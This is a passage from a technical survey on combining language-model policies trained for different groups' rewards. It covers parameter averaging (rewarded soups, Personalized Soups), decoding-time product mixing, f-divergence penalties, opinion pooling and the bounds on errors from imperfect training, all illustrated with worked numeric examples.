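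The exception was DPO, where the loss climbed steeply on the line toward the DPO model. This climb may come from how the loss was measured. It was based on the probability each model gave to the bare answer immediately after the question, which penalizes a model that reasons at length first. The DPO model does this, and it had the worst loss although it solved the most problems. Nikolich and colleagues varied the training method rather than the reward, so their results don't directly show what happens to policies that pursue different groups' rewards.

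### The two hypotheses

Rame and colleagues extend linear mode connectivity from one measure of error to several rewards. R_k(θ) denotes the average reward of type k for a policy with parameters θ. They state two working hypotheses, based on experiments rather than a general proof.

The first is linear mode connectivity for rewards:

R_k(Σ_i λ_i·θ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i·R_k(θ_i), for every reward k and every λ.

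On every reward, the merged policy does at least as well as the weighted average of the specialists' results.

The second is Pareto optimality. The merged policies, taken over all values of λ, form a Pareto coverage set. This means that for every attainable policy that cannot be improved on one reward without a loss on another, some merged policy earns the same average rewards.

In an ideal version of the running example, a policy is just a table with one score per response, and it exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. Training sets group A's table to (3, 0, 2) and group B's to (0, 2, 1). Averaging the tables gives (1.5, 1, 1.5), the same scores as the equal-weight average of the rewards, so the merged policy is the combined-reward policy, (0.384, 0.233, 0.384). In a real language model, the scores depend nonlinearly on the parameters, so the merged policy is not guaranteed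 to match the combined-reward policy.

Even the results in the table violate the first hypothesis. With λ at one half, the formula requires an average reward of at least 1.70 for A and 0.95 for B, but the merged policy gives A 1.92 and B only 0.85. On a plot of A's reward against B's, the merged policy still lies above the straight line between the two group policies, which gives B about 0.81 where A gets 1.92. Rame and colleagues check their experiments with such plots and take a curve above the line as support for the first hypothesis. Lying above the line is a weaker property than the formula, but probably the more useful one, because it means that merging beats choosing at random between the two group policies.

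### The lemma for weighted averages

Now suppose the user's own reward is a weighted average of the training rewards, Σ_i μ_i·R_i, with weights μ_i that are non-negative and sum to one. Rame and colleagues prove that if the second hypothesis holds, some λ makes the merged policy optimal for this reward. The proof takes two steps:

1. The best policy for the weighted average must be on the Pareto front. Otherwise another policy would do at least as well on every reward and better on one, and its weighted average would be higher.
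2. By the second hypothesis, some merged policy earns the same average rewards as that best policy, so it is just as good.

The lemma follows almost directly from the definition of a coverage set, so its conclusion depends on whether the second hypothesis holds. Rame and colleagues claim the result only for weighted averages and list this as a limitation. But the same two steps work for any welfare function of the groups' expected rewards that rises whenever one group's expected reward rises. If the second hypothesis held exactly, a developer could optimize any of these objectives by adjusting λ.

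### When the hypotheses hold

To show that the hypotheses are plausible, Rame and colleagues study a simplified setting in which every reward is a smooth hill in the space of parameters:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖².

The peak is at the specialist's parameters θ_i, and η_i is the steepness. This is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. The first hypothesis then holds automatically, because a hill of this shape always lies above the straight line between two of its points. Setting the derivative of Σ_i μ_i·R_i to zero gives its highest point:

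θ* = Σ_i μ_i·η_i·θ_i / Σ_i μ_i·η_i.

This is a weighted average of the specialists, so rewarded soups can reach it exactly. However, the right interpolation weights are proportional to μ_i·η_i, not μ_i. If A's hill is twice as steep as B's, a developer who wants to weigh the two groups equally should use λ = 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. This is one reason to search on validation prompts in step 4. In the paper's image captioning experiments, setting λ equal to μ was close to the best choice.

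The setting leaves out the KL penalty. If the developer subtracts the same penalty from every reward, the weighted average of the penalized rewards is the combined reward minus the penalty, which is the objective of combined-reward training. The result still holds if the penalized rewards are also hills of this kind.

In a more realistic version, the steepness differs between parameters, so the best blend does too. But rewarded soups uses one λ for all parameters. For two rewards, Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss in terms of M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness for any single parameter. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and both rewards count equally. Either specialist alone then has a combined score of 0.5, and the halfway merge has 0.75. The table shows the highest score the bound allows for any policy.

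| M | Halfway merge | Best possible policy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 1 |

The merge is nearly optimal if the two rewards have similar curvature, but it may be far from optimal if they don't. Rame and colleagues plot the bound for M = 2 and M = 10 but do not measure M in a trained model. Shi and colleagues later proved that weight averaging can miss the optimum.

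Rame and colleagues also adapt an older argument that relates averaged parameters to averaged predictions. If two networks have similar parameters, each one's output is roughly the merged network's output plus a correction proportional to the difference between its parameters and the merged ones. These corrections cancel in the weighted average of the two outputs. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance between the networks, so merging their parameters approximates averaging their predictions. In the captioning experiments, averaging the predictions worked better but took twice as much computation.

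### Tests on LLaMA-7B

The main language experiments use LLaMA-7B, a 2023 open model with 7 billion parameters, which Rame and colleagues tuned to follow instructions and then trained with PPO and LoRA. The clearest comparison is on summaries, where one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. The researchers trained one specialist on each reward and evaluated the merged policies for λ from 0 to 1. They then ran combined-reward training several times with different weights on the two rewards.

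They compare the two fronts by hypervolume. In their version, hypervolume is the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Summaries of | Rewarded soups | Combined-reward training |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

On news, the merged policies are about 8% worse, and on Reddit posts they are about 1% better. Performance is therefore similar overall, which is good for a method that needs only two training runs. The result held when the researchers doubled the length of training on news, which might have pushed the specialists too far apart to merge well.

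One article was about mobs in Malawi that attacked suspected vampires. The completeness specialist's summary included the killings and the no-go zones that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared. The faithfulness specialist's summary was only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The merged models' summaries mostly became shorter as λ moved toward faithfulness, but some included a death toll of nine that was in neither specialist's summary. Automatic measures of fluency showed no loss of quality in the merged models.

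On three other text tasks (answering technical questions, writing movie reviews and acting as an assistant), the comparison includes only one combined-reward run, with equal weights. The front of merged policies passed through its result. The reward models for these tasks all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so they poorly represent groups of people who want different things.

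### What happens when rewards conflict

Rame and colleagues report that rewarded soups compares better with combined-reward training when the rewards are more similar. For an image generator trained on two models of aesthetic taste, the merged policies beat combined-reward training. Combined-reward training won when they added a third reward, for images that a detector considered safe. The detector tended to flag low-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with the other two. In captioning, the merged policies also did worse than combined-reward training when one of the rewards was METEOR, a measure of caption quality. Training on METEOR worsened results on the other measures.

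They expect less favorable results when rewards are fully opposed, for two reasons. The specialists end up farther apart, which may break the linear connection between them, and M is probably larger, which loosens the bound. They also found that the second hypothesis does not hold strictly. In captioning, blending the specialists with a model trained on the equal-weight combined reward gave a better front than blending the specialists alone. They therefore suggest mixing the two orders by training a few policies on differently weighted combinations of the rewards, then averaging those policies' parameters.

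This is the most important limitation for groups, because a developer needs separate group policies only if the groups disagree. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to individual pairs of responses on which the values conflict. In a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two values favor different responses in a large share of the pairs. Training on such pairs, they argue, pulls the specialists' parameters in opposite directions. To address this, they compute the reward gap between the two responses under each value, put the gaps on a common scale, and train every specialist only on pairs where the gaps agree well enough.

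Filtering makes sense when the values are qualities that one answer can combine. It makes less sense for groups, because it removes the comparisons on which they disagree, which are the reason for training separate policies.

### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, took the idea from competing measures of quality to users with conflicting wishes. They defined two opposite preferences on each of three dimensions:

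- Expertise: an answer an elementary school student can follow, or one only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- Informativeness: concise, or complete with all the background.
- Style: friendly and funny, or unfriendly.

A user picks one preference per dimension, which gives eight combinations. Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, an open instruction-following model, and trained six policies with PPO, one per preference. GPT-4 acted as the annotator, choosing the better response according to one preference at a time. The method then averages the parameters of the three policies that match a user's choices.

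They compared it with five alternatives:

- The base model, with no information about preferences.
- Ordinary RLHF, trained on GPT-4's judgment of which response is better in general.
- Preference prompting, which writes the user's three preferences into the prompt of the base model.
- Multitask training, which teaches the model to imitate the responses that GPT-4 chose for each preference.
- Prompted-MORL, a form of combined-reward training. One policy reads the three preferences in the prompt, and its reward is the average of the three corresponding scores. Training covers all eight combinations.

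Prompted-MORL weakens the argument that combined-reward training has to fix one trade-off for everyone, because it trains a single policy that lets each user choose the blend in words.

Every method answered the same 50 prompts for each simulated user. A judge compared each pair of answers on every dimension, and the answer that won more dimensions won the comparison. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

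| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preference prompting | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Multitask training | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

Personalized Soups ranks first when GPT-4 is the judge and second when the 24 human crowdworkers are. Compared directly with Prompted-MORL, the other leading method, it won 53% of the time according to GPT-4 and 44% of the time according to people. Neither margin is convincing. The human result comes from 153 comparisons that had a winner, 86 for Prompted-MORL and 67 for Personalized Soups, and a gap this size could easily be chance. The researchers also used the 50 test prompts to decide which version of each policy to keep, so the absolute results may be somewhat inflated.

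The advantage of merging is clearer when preferences are added later. Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, raising the number of preference combinations to 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16, while Personalized Soups needed only two new policies. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. Human judges did not evaluate this test, and they had disagreed with GPT-4 in an earlier comparison of the same two methods.

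The models are old and their text is sometimes rough. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the blend for simple, concise and friendly answers answered, "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" Researchers still use rewarded soups as a baseline, for example in *Evolutionary Soups* (2026).

A larger gap for the question of groups is that the experiment never merges policies with opposing preferences. Every combination takes one preference from each dimension, so the concise policy is never merged with the complete one, or the friendly with the unfriendly. A developer would need such a merge to serve one group that wants two sentences and another that wants all the background with a single model.

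## The case for mixing group policies during generation

Mixing the output probabilities of group policies has a firmer basis than averaging their parameters, since nobody knows whether two policies will average well until they try it. If the group policies are the optima that KL-regularized training aims for, a developer can use them to compute the optimal policy for any weighted average of the group rewards, without further training or access to the reward models.

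### The product identity

The closed-form optimum for group i's reward is

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x,y)/β) / Z_i(x).

The merged policy follows in three steps.

1. Raise each group policy to the power of its group weight w_i and multiply the results:

   Π_i π_i^(w_i) = π_ref^(Σ_i w_i) · exp(Σ_i w_i·r_i/β) / Π_i Z_i^(w_i).

2. The group weights sum to one, so the power of π_ref is just π_ref.
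3. Each Z_i depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Z terms therefore divide every response's value by the same number, and they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

This leaves

Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ_i w_i·r_i(x,y)/β).

The right-hand side is the closed-form optimum for the weighted average of the rewards, so combining the reward models before training and merging the policies afterwards lead to the same policy. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) give a two-line version of this derivation in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*.

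With two groups and equal weights, the left-hand side is the geometric mean of the two probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The table compares this mean with the plain average in the running example.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's policy | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.260 | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| Group B's policy | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.76 | 1.58 |
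| Geometric mean before rescaling | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0.252 | | |
| Geometric mean after rescaling | 0.384 | 0.233 | 0.384 | 1.92 | 0.85 |
| Plain average | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.252 | 1.70 | 0.95 |

The rescaled geometric mean is exactly the policy that combined-reward training gave for equal weights. The plain average instead amounts to flipping a coin for each prompt and answering with one group's policy, so it often produces a response that is one group's favorite and the other group's least favorite.

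The geometric mean gives the compromise y3 more probability than the reference policy does, even though neither group policy does. A response has a high geometric mean only if neither group policy makes it very unlikely. Both policies give y3 a probability of about a quarter, while A's policy gives y2 almost none. The plain average still gives y2 35%.

The plain average is slightly better than the geometric mean for group B, but it scores lower on the objective of combined-reward training, 1.31 against 1.36.

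Changing the group weights only requires repeating the multiplication.

| Weights for A and B | Merged policy | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.562, 0.098, 0.341 | 2.37 | 0.54 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.384, 0.233, 0.384 | 1.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.40, 0.60 | 0.310, 0.310, 0.379 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.210, 0.444, 0.346 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 bring B back to its reference level of 1.00, and A still gets slightly more than its own reference level of 1.67.

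### What the identity requires

The identity assumes that all group policies start from the same reference policy, use the same β and reach their optimum.

If the values of β differ, the group with the weaker penalty gets extra influence. Suppose A's policy was trained with β = 0.5 and B's with β = 1. The equal-weight product is then proportional to π_ref · exp(r_A + r_B/2), which counts A twice as much as B. A developer who knows both values can correct this. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show for a single reward that

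π_ref^(1−λ) · π^λ,

after rescaling, is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/λ. Setting λ = 1/2 doubles the penalty and λ = 2 halves it, with no new training. In the example, the developer can therefore use exponents of 0.25 for A's policy, 0.5 for B's and 0.25 for the reference policy. The result is the equal-weight optimum for β = 1.

Real training only approximates the optimum, so the product of real group policies is not exactly the combined-reward policy. But Kurennoy and colleagues point out another reason to use it. For any set of policies, the rescaled product is the policy μ with the smallest weighted average divergence from them, Σ_i w_i · KL(μ ‖ π_i). This sum equals KL(μ ‖ p) − log Z_w, where p is the rescaled product and Z_w is the sum of the products before rescaling. Only the first term depends on μ, and it is zero only when μ is p. In the running example, Z_w is about 0.657,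 so the smallest possible average divergence is about 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the plain average.

This makes the product of the group policies a reasonable compromise between them, even when they were imperfectly trained. But if a policy represents its group badly, staying close to it does not help that group.

### Multi-objective decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, and rescaling the product over whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. The multi-objective decoding of Shi and colleagues avoids this by applying the product to one token at a time:

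1. Give the prompt and the text so far to every group policy.
2. For each possible next token s, multiply the policies' probabilities, each raised to its group weight: Π_i π_i(s)^(w_i).
3. Choose the token with the largest product.
4. Add this token to the text for all the policies, and repeat until the response ends.

The full algorithm can also keep several partial responses at once and extend the best ones, a procedure known as beam search.

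Step 2 is easy to compute. A language model first gives every token a score, called a logit, and then exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability is therefore its logit minus a number that is the same for all tokens. Taking the logarithm of the product gives

Σ_i w_i · logit_i(s) − constant,

so the developer only has to add up the logits, weighted by the group weights. The result matches the identity exactly for one-token responses, but for longer ones the token-by-token rule only approximates the product over whole responses.

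Shi and colleagues note that averaging parameters has the same effect as mixing outputs if the group policies differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging that layer averages the logits. Fine-tuning usually changes other layers too, and the two methods then give different results. Output mixing also uses the group weights directly as exponents, whereas rewarded soups may need a search for the right interpolation weights. But output mixing has to run every group policy for every token. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it generally did better than weight averaging.

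The identity describes a probability distribution, so always choosing the top token departs from it. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in the running example, the merged policy gives y3 a probability of 0.379, but step 3 would choose y3 every time. One group's average reward would rise from 1.69 to 2 and the other's would stay at about 1, but the divergence from the reference policy would be much larger. To follow the distribution instead, a developer can rescale the products in step 2 and sample from them.

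### Penalties other than KL

Shi and colleagues extend the method to f-divergence penalties, which have the form β · E[f(π/π_ref)]. The average is over the reference policy's responses, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t·log t gives the KL penalty used so far.

With these penalties too, the optimal policy determines the reward. Write f′ for the derivative of f and g for the inverse function of f′. At the optimum,

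π_i = π_ref · g(r_i/β − Z_i), and therefore r_i = β · f′(π_i/π_ref) + β · Z_i.

Here Z_i is again a constant for each prompt, though it is now subtracted inside g. The developer recovers each group's reward up to a constant from the ratio π_i/π_ref, averages the recovered rewards and converts the average back into a policy:

π = π_ref · g(Σ_i w_i · f′(π_i/π_ref) − Z).

For the KL penalty, g is exponential, the reference policy cancels, and the formula reduces to the product. For the forward KL divergence, with f(t) = −log t, the decoding rule is a weighted harmonic mean of the group policies' probabilities.

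The method needs a penalty that keeps every response's probability above zero. Shi and colleagues call the function f that defines such a penalty a barrier function. The KL divergence qualifies, but total variation and the chi-squared divergence do not. They show why with an example that has four responses and no penalty. Group A gives y1 a reward of 1 and y2 a reward of −1, and group B does the reverse. Either y3 or y4 gives both groups 1/2, and the other gives both groups 0. A's policy always answers y1 and B's always answers y2, whether the good compromise is y3 or y4, so no method that merges these policies can reliably find it. The KL penalty preserves the information about second choices that merging needs.

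For most of these penalties, the constant Z is inside g and does not cancel, so computing it requires a sum over all possible responses. Shi and colleagues avoid this sum by instead looking for the response with the highest probability under the reference policy among those whose combined reward reaches some threshold. The response that maximizes the formula without Z solves this problem for some threshold. Because g is increasing, any response with a higher reference probability and at least as much combined reward would also have a higher score. The argument uses the Legendre transform, which describes a convex function by its slopes, and g is the derivative of the Legendre transform of f.

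This guarantee is limited because its threshold is the chosen response's own reward. The reference policy's most probable response would also satisfy it, with a lower threshold. The result is stronger for the KL penalty, where the response with the largest product is also the most probable one under the combined-reward policy.

### Models of different sizes

Weight averaging needs models with the same architecture and starting point. Output mixing only needs the models to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens. For example, Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, one for safety and one for general quality.

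The coding model learned by imitating example answers, without a reward. To include it, Shi and colleagues assume that imitation implicitly optimizes a hidden reward under a KL penalty. The three models also don't share a reference policy. If they share β, the algebra still works, but the merged policy is optimal relative to a weighted geometric mean of their reference policies. Changing the group weights therefore changes both the trade-off between the rewards and the reference policy used in the KL penalty.

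Shi and colleagues also propose a cheaper variant for large models. The developer trains a small model for each group and leaves the large model untouched. The score of each token is

π_large · Π_i π_small,i^(w_i) / π_small,

where π_small is the small model before group training. Dividing by π_small leaves only the factor exp(Σ_i w_i·r_i/β), which the developer applies to the large model. This makes it affordable to add groups, provided that the preferences the small models learned also make sense for the large model's responses.

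### Image generators

The identity also applies to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model samples the next version of the image from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network predicts. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh et al., 2026) extends decoding-time realignment to these models, first for one reward and then for a weighted sum of several.

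A product of Gaussians raised to positive powers is also Gaussian, so each merged step has a simple formula. If the model for reward i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i², the merged step has

1/σ² = Σ_i w_i/σ_i² and μ = σ² · Σ_i w_i·μ_i/σ_i².

When the variances are equal, the merged mean is the weighted average of the means. For example, if one model's mean for some coordinate is 2 and the other's is 6, equal weights give a Gaussian centered on 4. Samples from the plain average of the two distributions would instead fall near 2 half the time and near 6 the other half.

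The derivation for several rewards leaves out the reference model's factor partway through, so the formula is correct only if the weights sum to one, as group weights do. The experiments test only the version with one reward and a changing penalty. Across 15 comparisons with models trained from scratch at the target penalty, the average difference on PickScore, a measure of how much people like an image, was 0.00036. That is small relative to the average score of 0.23, but it is about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014.

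Merging step by step is also an approximation for images. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) criticizes earlier methods, including DeRaDiff, for discarding terms, which introduces errors that are hard to measure. It defines the regularized training problem separately for each denoising step, so the closed form is exact for that problem.

### Pooling opinions

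Park and colleagues study similar averages of people's opinions. A pooling function turns N people's reported probabilities for the candidate answers into one distribution. The pooled probability of answer a is proportional to

[Σ_i P_i(a)^α]^(1/α),

or to the geometric mean of the reports when α = 0. With α = 1 this is the plain average. As α falls toward −∞, it approaches the minimum rule from their example of strategic annotators. The developer then trains one policy with DPO on answers sampled from the pooled distribution, so the pooling comes before training.

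Their theorem shows that power-mean pooling of the reports with parameter α gives the same distribution as combining the people's rewards with the log-mean-exponential rule, Agg_α, and converting the result into probabilities. Geometric pooling is the special case that corresponds to averaging the rewards.

The theorem assumes the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Under this model, P_i(a) = exp(R_i(a))/S_i, where S_i is the sum of the exponentials of person i's rewards. Substituting this into the rule for rewards gives

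exp(Agg_α(a)) = [(1/N) · Σ_i S_i^α · P_i(a)^α]^(1/α).

If every S_i is the same, it moves outside the brackets and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, which leaves the pooling formula.

The theorem also assumes that all people's rewards have a common lower bound, but its proof further requires the constants log S_i to be equal for everyone. In the running example, both groups have a lowest reward of 0, but S_A is 28.47 and S_B is 11.11. With α = 1, pooling gives the plain average, (0.398, 0.350, 0.252), while combining the rewards gives (0.533, 0.212, 0.255). The two agree only if the developer first shifts each group's rewards so that the sums of their exponentials are equal. Plain averaging therefore implicitly chooses the missing zero point of each group's rewards. Geometric pooling (α = 0) needs no such choice, because the S_i multiply every answer's score by the same factor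 and cancel.

The result also applies to group policies, which have the Plackett-Luce form when the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. More generally, the reference policy factors out, and pooling group policies with parameter α corresponds to combining rewards with parameter α/β, again after shifting each group's rewards.

Geometric pooling is also externally Bayesian, meaning that updating every opinion on the same new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and updating afterwards. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor, much as a Bayesian update does. So if a developer adds a safety reward that applies equally to all groups, then in the exact theory, training every group policy on it before merging gives the same result as training the merged policy on it afterwards. Plain averaging lacks this property.

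### Whether mixing policies avoids the problems of mixing rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that developers should stop combining rewards. They say weights on rewards are an unreliable way to set a trade-off because rewards differ in scale and calibration. They also say that when training combines conflicting rewards into one signal, the rewards interfere with each other in every update, and the resulting policy does worse on all of them.

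The product identity weakens the argument about scale because, at the optimum, mixing policies is equivalent to mixing rewards. A group with larger reward gaps therefore has the same extra influence whether developers combine rewards before training or mix policies during generation. Liang and colleagues standardize each reward within a batch of responses to deal with scale, but a developer can also do that before adding the rewards.

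Their argument about competing updates is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how close real training gets to the optimum. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that favors responses that fail on at least one reward. During generation, it adds the positive policies' logits, weighted by α_k, and subtracts the negative policy's logits, weighted by γ, where the α_k sum to 1 + γ. To save memory, all the policies share one network and differ only in a short trained prefix. Since the positive policies all update this network, their rewards can still conflict there. The negative policy learns from a nonlinear combination of all the rewards, so PRISM also does some combining before training.

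Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on science questions, with one reward for correct answers and one for correct formatting. It beat the best method that combined rewards by 17.8 points on one 1.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.6 points on a 3-billion-parameter model. They report a lead of 8.0 points on a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the component scores they list give a lead of only about 2.6. The advantage may depend heavily on the model. Correctness and formatting are also poor stand-ins for groups that disagree, since nearly every user wants both.

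## Where merged policies depart from combined-reward training

The product identity holds exactly only if the developer trains every group policy to its optimum from the same reference policy, with the same β and a penalty such as KL, and then multiplies the probabilities of whole responses. Real systems usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and weight averaging doesn't multiply probabilities.

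The closed-form solution implies that any policy π scores β · KL(π ‖ π*) below the optimal policy π* on the regularized objective. In the running example with equal weights and β = 1, the optimal policy scores 1.36 and the untrained reference policy scores 1.33, so training gains about 0.026. A merged policy that falls short of the optimum by more than this is worse than the untrained one by the developer's own objective.

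### Unequal penalties

Suppose the developer trained each group's policy with its own penalty strength β_i, so that π_i ∝ π_ref · exp(r_i/β_i). Raising π_i to the power w_i·β_i/β turns its reward factor into exp(w_i·r_i/β), which is what the combined optimum for strength β needs. These powers no longer sum to one, so the reference policy has to make up the difference:

π ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σ_i w_i·β_i/β) · Π_i π_i^(w_i·β_i/β).

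A developer who overlooks the different penalties and uses the plain group weights as exponents gets

Π_i π_i^(w_i) ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ_i w_i·r_i/β_i).

This policy is optimal for a different problem from the intended one. That problem has group weights proportional to w_i/β_i and a penalty strength of 1/Σ_i(w_i/β_i). In the earlier case, with β = 0.5 for A and β = 1 for B, equal exponents produce the optimal policy for weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B and a penalty strength of 2/3.

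| Exponents | Merged policy | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for β | 0.384, 0.233, 0.384 | 1.92 | 0.85 |
| Plain group weights | 0.574, 0.078, 0.348 | 2.42 | 0.50 |

The uncorrected merge lowers the intended objective by 0.11, about four times as much as training raises it. The developer would not notice this from the output, because the merged policy still writes sensible responses and A's members are happier than before.

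If the developer can choose β, the correction doesn't need the reference policy. Setting β = Σ_i w_i·β_i, which is 0.75 here, makes the group policies' exponents sum to one, with 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A larger β gives the reference policy a positive exponent, while a smaller β gives it a negative exponent, which means dividing by the reference policy's probabilities. For β = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for the reference. Dividing by small probabilities magnifies any errors in them, so it is safer to train the group policies with small β_i and weaken the reward's effect when merging.

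A policy that stops training early stays closer to the reference policy than the β in its training settings implies, so in a merge it behaves roughly like a policy with a larger β.

### Group policies that fall short of their optimum

Shi and colleagues bound the cost of imperfect training. Write p_i for group i's exact optimum and π_i for the policy that training actually produced. Their bound uses two numbers:

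- L is the largest gap between log p_i(y|x) and log π_i(y|x) over all groups, prompts and responses.
- C is an upper limit on KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) for every group and prompt. Here the average runs over the reference policy's responses, whereas the training penalty averages over the trained policy's responses.

If V* is the value of the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards and V is the value of the merged policy, then

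V* − V ≤ 2·exp(C)·L.

The values are in units of β, so the developer multiplies by β to convert the loss into units of reward.

The factor exp(C) turns out to be unnecessary. A short argument gives a tighter bound from L alone:

1. Let e(y) = Σ_i w_i·(log π_i(y|x) − log p_i(y|x)) be the weighted average error on a response. It lies between −L and L.
2. The merged policy is the optimal policy with each probability multiplied by exp(e(y)) and then rescaled.
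3. The rescaling shifts every log-probability by at most another L, so the merged and optimal policies differ by at most 2L on any response. The loss is therefore at most 2L.
4. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, sharpens this to L²/2, which is the smaller of the two whenever L is below 4.

In the running example, C is about 0.58. If every log-probability is accurate to within L = 0.1, the bound of Shi and colleagues allows a loss of 0.36, far more than the gain from training, while the L²/2 bound allows only 0.005. The L²/2 bound also holds for a policy trained directly on the combined reward with errors of up to L, so multiplying the policies doesn't amplify their errors.

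L is a worst case over whole responses. If a language model misjudges each token's log-probability by 0.05, always in the same direction, its error reaches 10 after 200 tokens, and neither bound is useful. Shi and colleagues argue that C stays small because developers limit the divergence from the reference policy and stop training early. But C also adds up over tokens, and a C of 10 would multiply L by more than 40,000.

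The worst errors occur when a group policy puts too much probability on one response. Suppose that A's training overshoots and moves nearly all of y3's probability to y1, giving (0.955, 0.035, 0.010) instead of (0.705, 0.035, 0.260). A's average reward rises from 2.64 to 2.89. Merging this policy with B's at equal weights gives (0.592, 0.308, 0.100). The probability of the compromise y3 falls from 38% to 10%, because merging multiplies the policies' probabilities, so one policy that nearly rules out a response can make it unlikely in the merged policy. The loss is 0.21, so the merged policy is much worse than the reference. A developer who judges each group policy only by its own group's reward, without the KL penalty, would pick policies that merge badly.

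Errors in the group policies can also cancel. If they are independent, their weighted average is typically smaller than any one of them, and the merged policy may end up closer to the optimum than a single training run on the combined reward. Rame and colleagues speculate that something similar explains the cases where rewarded soups beat combined-reward training, because averaging parameters may reduce the random variation between training runs.

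### Penalties that erase second choices

Merging also needs a penalty that makes each group policy reflect the group's preferences over every response. Shi and colleagues give a four-response example without this penalty, in which one compromise response gives each group a reward of 1/2 and every other response averages 0. The group policies are the same whether the compromise is y3 or y4, so any rule that merges them must return the same policy in both versions. If that policy chooses y3 with probability p and y4 with probability q, its average reward is p/2 in one version and q/2 in the other. Since p + q is at most 1, its average reward in the worse version is at most 1/4, half of what combined-reward training would achieve.

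Shi and colleagues prove that, for every merging rule and every f-divergence penalty without a barrier, scaling up the rewards makes the loss from merging arbitrarily large. They call f a barrier function if its slope f′ has no finite value at zero. When the slope is finite, a large enough reward gap outweighs the penalty and pushes a response's probability to zero, after which lowering its reward further doesn't change the policy.

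The chi-squared penalty, with f(t) = (t − 1)², behaves this way in the running example. With β = 0.5, the optimal policies are (2/3, 0, 1/3) for A and (0, 2/3, 1/3) for B. A's reward for y2 is 0, but A's policy would be identical if that reward were 1, −2 or −100. The best policy for the combined rewards is not:

| A's reward for y2 | A's policy | Best policy for the equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
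| 1 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 0.389, 0.222, 0.389 |
| −2 or lower | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 0.500, 0, 0.500 |

A developer who combines the reward models first has the missing numbers and finds the right policy in every row, while one who merges the policies can't tell the rows apart.

The KL penalty avoids this in theory, because every response keeps some probability and the reward can be recovered from its exact value. In practice, the problem returns when β is very small. With β = 0.1, A's optimal policy makes y2 about 10 trillion times less likely than y1. Training would never sample y2, so it could not determine whether the right ratio was 10 trillion or 10 million.

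### Mixing one token at a time

The identity multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but output mixing multiplies next-token probabilities and rescales them at every token. A two-token example shows the difference. Both groups' policies choose *a* or *b* as the first token with probability 0.5 each. After *a*, group A's policy gives *c* probability 0.9 and *d* 0.1, while group B's gives *c* 0.1 and *d* 0.9. After *b*, the two policies assign the same probabilities. The table combines all responses that start with *b*.

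| Response | Group A | Group B | Exact mixture, equal weights | Token-level mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| a, d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

For the exact mixture, the geometric means are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8, so the probability of starting with *a* is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Token-level mixing starts with *a* with probability 0.5, because both groups give it that probability. The groups' opposite preferences between *c* and *d* affect only the next token, after *a* has already been chosen.

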